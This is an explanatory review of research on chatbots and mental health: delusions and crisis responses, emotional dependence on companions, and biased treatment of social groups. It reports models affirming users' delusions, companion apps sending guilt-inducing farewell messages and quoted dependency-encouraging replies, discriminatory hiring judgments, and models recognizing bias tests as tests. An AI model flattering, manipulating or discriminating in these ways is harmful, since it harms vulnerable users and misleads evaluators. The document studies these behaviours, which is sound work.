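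About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development.

In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the cause is unknown. Different people may have begun sending feedback, or users may have come to trust the model with more. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

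OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two rows correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures are subject to the classification errors that affect any search for rare events, and they include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. They show how many people in possible crisis receive answers from ChatGPT, which is a good reason to make those answers safe, but not how many people it has harmed.

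### What psychiatric records show

Clinical records contain more information about patients but less about their conversations. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that these terms appeared in 126 patients' notes and that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38, while others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that chatbot use may have aggravated. But 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

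The 38 cases are probably an undercount, because doctors there did not routinely ask about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* acknowledges that a note mentioning both a chatbot and a worsening illness does not prove that one caused the other.

The newest and largest study of patient records, by Bergson and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It covered 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the researchers classified 28 of these patients (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Of the 28, 61% were in their first psychotic episode. Chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and were the object of the delusion in 21%, but had rarely set off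 new symptoms.

The 0.013% is a share of everyone treated for any mental health problem, most of whom had no psychosis, so the share among psychotic patients who use chatbots must be higher. Bergson and colleagues observe that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and they connect this with that model's sycophancy. The timing is consistent with this, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing over the same period. The study comes from a single hospital system, and nobody has clinically validated its rating scale.

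### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can cause illness comes from individual cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and gradually began discussing personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market, and that it would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming this belief, and he wrote to several politicians. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

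Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first episode often comes in early adulthood, and restless activity is a typical sign of mania, so the heavy chatbot use may have been partly a symptom. Other cases also have competing explanations. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman with no earlier psychosis who tried to reach her dead brother through GPT-4o, but she had started using it after a "36-hour sleep deficit". In Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, substance use had brought on the mania before the chatbot backed the patient's delusions and contradicted medical advice.

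Skeptics reply that people have always had delusions about the technology of their time. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* cites patients who believed that radio or television was sending them messages. The Vanderbilt records partly support this view, since another 28 patients had delusions about AI without any evidence that they had used it. However, a radio plays the same program whatever its listener believes, and the commentary itself accepts that a fluent system that responds to the user is new and can make a delusion seem confirmed.

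The claim that chatbots can worsen delusions has the most support of the three positions. It fits most of the Vanderbilt cases, and models often affirm delusional statements in tests. It is still unclear whether chatbots can make a healthy person ill. Researchers would need to know whether symptoms began before or after the heavy use to settle this. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and scientists at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

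### Detecting a crisis and responding to it

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and refer people to crisis lines or professionals. In September 2025, it also began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

The company released an updated GPT-5 the next month. In OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the new model's answers were rated compliant with the company's guidelines, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. For suicide and self-harm, the figure was 91%, up from 77%. Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health and 52% fewer on self-harm. These results are not directly comparable with the automated scores because the two comparisons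 use different older models. OpenAI also used the same kind of guidelines to train the model and to score it, and a high score does not show that users fared better.

It is unclear how much the reasoning itself contributes. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, setting GPT-5.4 to reason more lowered delusional behaviors by 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Routing a conversation from GPT-4o to a newer model could still help the user, because the newer model may be safer for other reasons.

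Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and consults only when there is a serious concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses across conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It does not give the starting rates, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. The feature covers only self-harm and violence, and a growing delusion may involve neither.

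A referral helps only if the person acts on it. Many people in the March study went through repeated crises while chatting, and its researchers suggest that human crisis workers could join a flagged conversation. OpenAI has introduced a milder version of this idea, which lets adults name a trusted contact who may receive an alert.

Simulated patients can be used to test whether a model detects a user's gradual mental decline. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a simulated man who is isolated and sleepless and slowly becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never identified the problem. GPT-4o first described it in clinical terms on day 22, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3.

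Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually recognized that the man was ill and offered him support, but they never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 urged him to do so on 28 of the 30 days but offered little comfort, and Sterna and colleagues consider its early alarm premature. Claude Opus 4.5 combined support with advice to step away. Each model had only one conversation, and the script continued regardless of what the model wrote, whereas a real person told on the third day to see a psychiatrist might do so or might switch to a chatbot that agrees with him.

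### Lawsuits

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has since combined a number of the ChatGPT cases into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. OpenAI responds that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The cases may bring into evidence complete chat logs, which researchers have so far had to obtain from volunteers.

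## Emotional dependence on chatbots

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they rely on it for comfort or company and either find it hard to cut back or use it in place of other people. Dependence does not require a false belief. For example, a widower may know exactly what a chatbot is and still talk to it every evening instead of phoning his daughter.

Many people use chatbots for company at least occasionally. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which 33% had turned to AI for company or comfort during the previous year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Far more of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than companion apps such as Replika. Most of this use is not dependence. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed heightened attachment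 to it.

### How attachment forms

Attachment often begins when someone tells a chatbot about a problem, gets a sympathetic answer and finds it easier to confide the next time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) links this to the impression that a chatbot does not judge, which encourages people to disclose more and then to rely on the chatbot more. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found the same sequence in chat logs. One man repeatedly talked to a character called Psychologist about a girl he liked, and came to depend on it for advice about her.

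*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains emotional bonds with chatbots using attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the tie between infants and their caregivers. People seek closeness to an attachment figure, turn to it for comfort, feel distress when they lose it and draw confidence from it. A chatbot is available at any hour, answers every message and rarely criticizes, which no friend can match. In one study that the paper cites, regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

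Giving a chatbot a name, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations can make talking to it feel like a continuing relationship. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five profiles and found deep companionship even among users who did not think the AI had feelings.

An emotional bond with a chatbot can displace relationships with people by taking up time. It may also change what users expect of others, since a friend who is tired or wants to talk about her own troubles compares badly with a chatbot that asks for nothing. De Freitas suggests that a chatbot that acts lonely or hurt makes users want to look after it, which leaves them with less care to give to people.

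### Farewell messages and the business of engagement

Companion apps usually earn more when people use them more. De Freitas and colleagues audited how these apps reply when a user says goodbye and found emotionally manipulative replies on five major apps. One chatbot answered, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described its character grabbing the user's wrist to stop them from leaving. In an experiment with the general public, such replies significantly increased engagement. The result shows that the tactic works on people who have no long history with the app, although some may have answered out of politeness, and staying for a few more messages is not dependence.

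General-purpose chatbots can become more like companions without any such tactic, because developers train them on ratings of short conversations. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior, such as simulated emotion or claims of personal experience. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a 1-to-10 scale.

### Measuring loneliness and dependence

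Many of these studies use some form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks how often people agree with statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". The full version has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 60. A person's answer to that statement is unlikely to change in an afternoon, but their answer to "how lonely do you feel right now?" can change in minutes. A chatbot can therefore reduce how lonely someone feels in the moment without changing their score on the UCLA scale.

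For dependence, Kirk and colleagues combined self-reports with a test of behavior. They asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. At the end of the study, they also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, so politeness alone is unlikely to explain it. (The researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random, however.)

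### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence for a benefit comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and colleagues. Talking to a companion chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Watching YouTube did little for loneliness, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, and an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. Feeling heard explained most of the difference.

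Over a week of daily use, the relief returned with each conversation but did not build up. Even temporary relief has some value for people who are housebound or have nobody to call at night. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened to them without it, but if even some of them are right, an average loneliness score would not measure the app's most important effect.

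Some evidence suggests longer-lasting benefits too. In a six-week study that De Freitas describes, students with a wellness-oriented companion app reported better well-being and felt more connected to their university than students without it. The comparison group received nothing, so having any daily activity may explain part of the gain.

### Trials lasting several weeks

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice to talk about different kinds of topics. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, had less contact with real people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

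The trial does not establish that finding as an effect of heavy use, although it is often reported as one. The researchers randomized the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to chat, so lonelier people may have chatted more. The first version of the paper reported some differences between voice and text that a later version did not confirm. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

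In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and checked time-stamped screenshots to make sure they did. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

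With about 78 people in each group, this trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But their scores on the social health scale had not changed more than other people's, so they may have been describing how they felt about the chatbot rather than actual changes in those relationships.

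*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day, students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is stronger because new students who have met can also become friends outside the study, although the possibility of meeting is itself something a chatbot cannot offer.

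The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the most detailed trials. In the main one, Kirk and colleagues had the 2,028 adults from their survey talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary how warm it was, they changed its internal activations h to

h + λv

where v is a direction associated with relationship-seeking behavior and λ sets the dose, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They also randomized whether people discussed personal or political topics and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

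In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people who used warm models were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used cold ones, and afterwards they were more interested in seeking AI companionship.

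Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addictions. About 23% of participants showed it. The share was roughly 4 percentage points higher among people assigned to a warm model than among those assigned to a cold one, or about one additional person in every 23. When people also discussed personal topics, it was one additional person in 11. These patterns come from a month of ratings and are not diagnoses. Some of the sadness may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending, since it rose mainly in the last week.

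After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who had discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics helped a little, rather than that discussing personal matters did harm.

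In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the institute also had 2,302 people hold a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. Their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had talked to a chatbot about hobbies. The study is useful evidence about whether people follow chatbot advice, but one conversation is too little to test dependence.

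### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, an app with many chatbot personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start tended to use it more, and more for companionship, in the second survey. Heavier use in the second survey was associated with lower well-being and less time with other people in person.

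The links are small. An increase of one standard deviation in initial intensity of use predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Initial use had no significant link to later well-being beyond this indirect one.

About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences statistically, but the correction cannot account for unmeasured reasons for dropping out.

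The claim that chatbots lower well-being by displacing time with other people has a more basic weakness. Zhang and colleagues measured that time only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and well-being. They could have gotten the same results if people first lost contact with friends, became unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. They call their results "consistent with" displacement, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

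More frequent surveys give a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Lonely people may seek out chatbots and then become a little lonelier, which would be consistent with both results. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, and Folk told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives might explain both trends.

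### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare companion chatbots with different alternatives. The chatbots do well when compared with watching YouTube or doing nothing, but poorly when compared with a fellow student. Results also look better minutes after a conversation than weeks later. No trial has yet followed people for a year and included a group assigned not to use a chatbot.

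The users differ as well. The experiments recruited mostly ordinary adults and told them to chat, while many Character.AI users had sought out a companion and used it for over a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who look to companions for emotional support. These people stand to benefit most from company and may also be harmed most, so a trial with average participants could show no effect even if some isolated users improve and others get worse.

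Chatbot use can also help a person in one respect and harm them in another. Sahandi and Banks found that people with closer bonds to an AI felt much more cared for in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly linked to their general loneliness. Petrova (2026) reports a similar split in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*.

On balance, chatbots do provide short-term relief, and a few weeks of moderate use does little measurable harm to most adults. Some evidence suggests that prolonged use makes people lonelier, but it is weak.

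### CoMPASS and how models respond to growing attachment

Developers cannot wait a year to learn whether a new model encourages dependence, so CoMPASS, a benchmark published in November 2026, tests how the model behaves toward the user instead. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four users, including a recently widowed retiree called Ray. Each conversation began with an ordinary request. Over up to 12 exchanges, the simulated user then increasingly treated the chatbot as human, expressed growing affection, handed over decisions, or did all three. In a control condition, the user did none of these. The study tested eight models in a total of 800 conversations.

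A judge scored every reply on several signals from 0 (sets a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the user). The overall score is

overall = (A + T + D)/3

where A is acceptance of human traits, T averages two signals of attachment, such as returning the user's affection, and D averages three signals of dependency, such as endorsing the chatbot as a substitute for people. The table gives each model's average across all conditions.

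| Model | Human traits | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
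| Grok, older fast version | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the user escalated in all three ways at once, the overall score rose significantly for every model except the two Claude models. One response from Grok 4.1 Fast was "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7". Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that post-training matters more than scale.

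The judge in the table was Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users, and Anthropic's models ranked best. The ranking does not appear to result from the judge's bias, because a second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically. The judges disagreed about the size of the differences, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single score. The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest under Claude and 2.4 times under GPT-5.2, which rarely gave a zero. When Singh and colleagues tested whether each kind of pressure raised the matching score, 22 of 24 results were significant under Claude and 12 under GPT-5.2.

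These results are for models that were free to use in April 2026, tested with a simulated user instructed to keep escalating. They do not show how many real users become dependent. A very low score is not necessarily best for users, because rejection can hurt. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other models.

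### Which limits have been tested

Kirk and colleagues' trial is also the best test of a countermeasure, which is to make chatbots less warm. Cooler models produced less attachment, and people found them just as helpful and came to like them better over time. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5), not far above the 0.28 that the researchers estimated for the median model of 2025, so a slightly warmer model could be enough to increase attachment. But a company that makes its chatbot cooler may lose users to a friendlier rival, and participants in the trial could not switch to one.

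Removing the model's memory had little effect. Warm models still seemed to know people personally without access to earlier conversations. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that reminding users they are talking to a machine may not help much either, because people in these relationships often know it already. The argument has not been tested there, but it fits well with Sahandi and Banks's study, in which some users felt close to an AI without attributing feelings to it.

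Companies have introduced other limits with less evidence. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in 2025, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s later that year. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) recommends banning sexualized companions for minors and manipulative design for everyone. A ban on chatbot replies that make users feel guilty for leaving has the clearest support, since experiments show that these replies keep people talking, and they have no obvious benefit for users. None of the trials above tested break reminders or age checks, and they enrolled adults or university students, so they provide little evidence about children. This is a large gap, because 72% of US teenagers in a 2025 survey that De Freitas cites had used an AI companion at least once.

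Steering users toward other people is promising, given how well texting a fellow student worked in the UBC trial. Zhang and colleagues suggest companion chatbots that join users' conversations with a partner, relatives or friends. But the students in the trial had someone to text from the start, and persuading an isolated user to find someone is much harder for a chatbot.

When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health, and many described the companion they knew as gone. OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 provoked a similar but weaker reaction. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. The Reddit posts show that a safety measure can hurt people who are already attached, but they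 come from people upset enough to write, and they do not show how long the grief lasted or whether some users were better off a year later. A company can avoid much of that harm by setting limits on romantic role-play before users form a bond, but for existing users it has to choose between prolonging the attachment and breaking it.

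## Unequal treatment of social groups

People whom a model treats worse because of their sex, race or language usually cannot tell, because the unfairness shows only when researchers compare the model's answers about different people. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never have used the model that screened the application or seen what it wrote.

A model can demean a group, for example by writing slurs or making every nurse in its stories a woman. It can make unequal decisions, such as recommending one applicant over an equally qualified one from another group. It can also serve some groups worse, for example by answering a medical question correctly in English but incorrectly in Tagalog. Good behavior in one of these respects is weak evidence of good behavior in the others, so a model that writes politely about an ethnic group may still rank applicants from that group lower.

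### From training text to answers

LLMs learn which words tend to occur together. Research cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that letters of recommendation describe women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones. A model that learns from such letters will give "supportive" a higher probability after a woman's name than after a man's, although nobody wrote a rule about gender. Web text also contains slurs and hate speech that later reappear in models' answers, according to Chen and colleagues.

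A shortage of training text also causes unequal treatment. African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), and the filters that clean the data remove it disproportionately. Post-training can make this worse, because reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in this dialect and often scored them lower, which steers a chatbot toward mainstream English.

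Languages with little text online face the same shortage. Testers can measure the gap in service by asking a model the same questions, with known answers, in several languages and comparing its accuracy. Native speakers need to check the translations, since errors in them can lower the score of a model that handles the language well. The dialect figures above suggest a cause of worse service but do not measure how much worse the answers are.

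### Questions that a model should not answer

The bias test BBQ contains 58,492 questions about nine characteristics, such as gender and religion, and two combinations of them. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains that each question comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is "unknown". The clear version adds a fact that settles the question. For example, if the question is whether Maria or John is strong, the added fact could be that John could not lift his gym bag.

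The test also includes questions in both a negative and a non-negative form. According to *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of the test, a model that names the same person for both forms may favor a word, while one that names the man for the bad trait and the woman for the good one is probably following a stereotype.

For ambiguous questions, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score as

score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

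where r is the share of answers other than "unknown" that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, and 15 of its other 20 answers fit the stereotype. Then r is 0.75 and the score is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. A negative score means that the answers go against the stereotype, as *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which describes a Filipino version, points out.

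A score of 0 is hard to interpret alone, because a model can get it by always answering "unknown" or by always picking a person at random. The unambiguous questions also matter, because a model could answer every ambiguous one correctly by always saying "unknown".

### Prejudice against a dialect

A question that names an ethnic group is easy to recognize as a test of prejudice, so researchers can change only the dialect instead. They might show a model "he be working late" or "he is usually working late", then ask what the speaker is like or which job would suit them.

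In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly. When only the dialect suggested the speaker's race, the models made negative associations and proposed less prestigious jobs. Overt stereotypes had become rarer, but covert ones persisted. *Dialect vs Demographics* notes that the gap was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

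Dialect bias persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports covert dialect bias in open and proprietary models, and finds that it grows when a model compares two texts directly. The study measured which stereotypes models associate with a text, so the effect of this bias on real decisions is uncertain.

### Measuring unequal decisions

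A common measure of inequality in hiring is the selection-rate ratio:

ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a model selects 30 of 100 women and 42 of 100 men, the ratio of selection rates is 0.30/0.42, or 0.71. Guidelines from the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" dates from 1978.

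The guidelines also warn against drawing conclusions from small numbers. In this example, the gap of 12 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 25 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men and the same rates, the interval would be about 8 to 16 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The ratio also depends on what share of applicants the employer selects. In an American experiment, fictitious applicants with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names. The gap was only 3.2 percentage points, but callbacks were so rare that the ratio was 0.67. If an employer called back more than half of all applicants, the same gap would give a ratio of about 0.95 and easily satisfy the rule.

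### Which way the bias runs in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this kind of experiment in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, with 14 models as the employer. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, and decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

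Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 had also favored men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their panel includes only one model from 2023.

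Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even smaller differences in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They changed the names on job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases, and had the models rate, approve or rank them. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one found in earlier research on charitable aid in hiring, but not in lending or emergency care.

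The two results are compatible. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favored Black-sounding names by 1.0 point in the first. If it had the same gap in the second study and the other four models had none, the average across the five would be 0.2 points, too small for that study to distinguish from zero. Pooling results can therefore obscure bias in a single model, which matters because an employer normally uses only one.

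### Why audits disagree

Realistic detail can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no bias in short test prompts. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's company description left the bias about as large.

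Results also depend on how an application signals a person's group. Names convey less than a full résumé, and models that prefer Black-sounding names in the United States may not favor minorities elsewhere. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on jobs in Singapore, using résumés without names but with languages, hobbies and volunteer work typical of different groups. Chinese and White men generally did best, and Malay and Indian women were often near the bottom. Some of these details could be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club, which may indicate technical interest. But when only the stated language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

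Models may also favor a group in one task and penalize it in another. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries. The two versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may differ in size in current products.

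Language models' advice has shown similar patterns of unequal treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an earlier audit that used 42 prompt templates and found that names associated with Black women led to the least advantageous advice.

Models often identify bias tests as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, and 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked the four candidates equally every time. They also tied candidates whose applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties may reflect otherwise identical content rather than hidden prejudice. The researchers got useful rankings only when they also varied the candidates' quality. List order then affected the rankings at least as much as race did, and being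 listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions.

### Instructions and explanations

Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove bias. Asking for reasons is also unreliable. In one of their tests, reasoning before the decision removed the bias, but it returned when the employer wanted only the top 10%. In the Singapore study, asking for a short explanation raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons, although some models improved.

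### Changing the data or the model

Better training data would address the cause, but cleaning it can backfire, as when filters remove a dialect along with unwanted text. Developers can also edit a model's internal activations as it runs. Karvonen and Marks found a direction u that distinguishes, say, Black from White candidates, and moved each activation v to the midpoint b along it:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

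Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. The edit typically reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point and always kept it below 2.5. It also worked when a college, rather than a name, suggested the candidate's race. The edit lowered scores on a test of broad knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to a model's internals, which most employers who rent a commercial model lack.

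*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested other changes that leave the prompt alone and found that they reduced bias on ambiguous BBQ questions with little loss of accuracy on the clear ones. Keeping that accuracy is important because a model that learns to say "unknown" whenever a question mentions religion or gender would refuse harmless questions and might ignore relevant differences. For example, a patient's sex can affect which drug is safe for her, even though it should not affect whether a doctor believes she is in pain.

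### Anonymous applications and human review

Removing names, a common remedy, may not be enough, because other details can reveal the same information. Models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from the résumés in Singapore. They inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages listed. Without the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. An employer could delete the languages, but a clinic that needs a Malay speaker would then lose information about a required skill.

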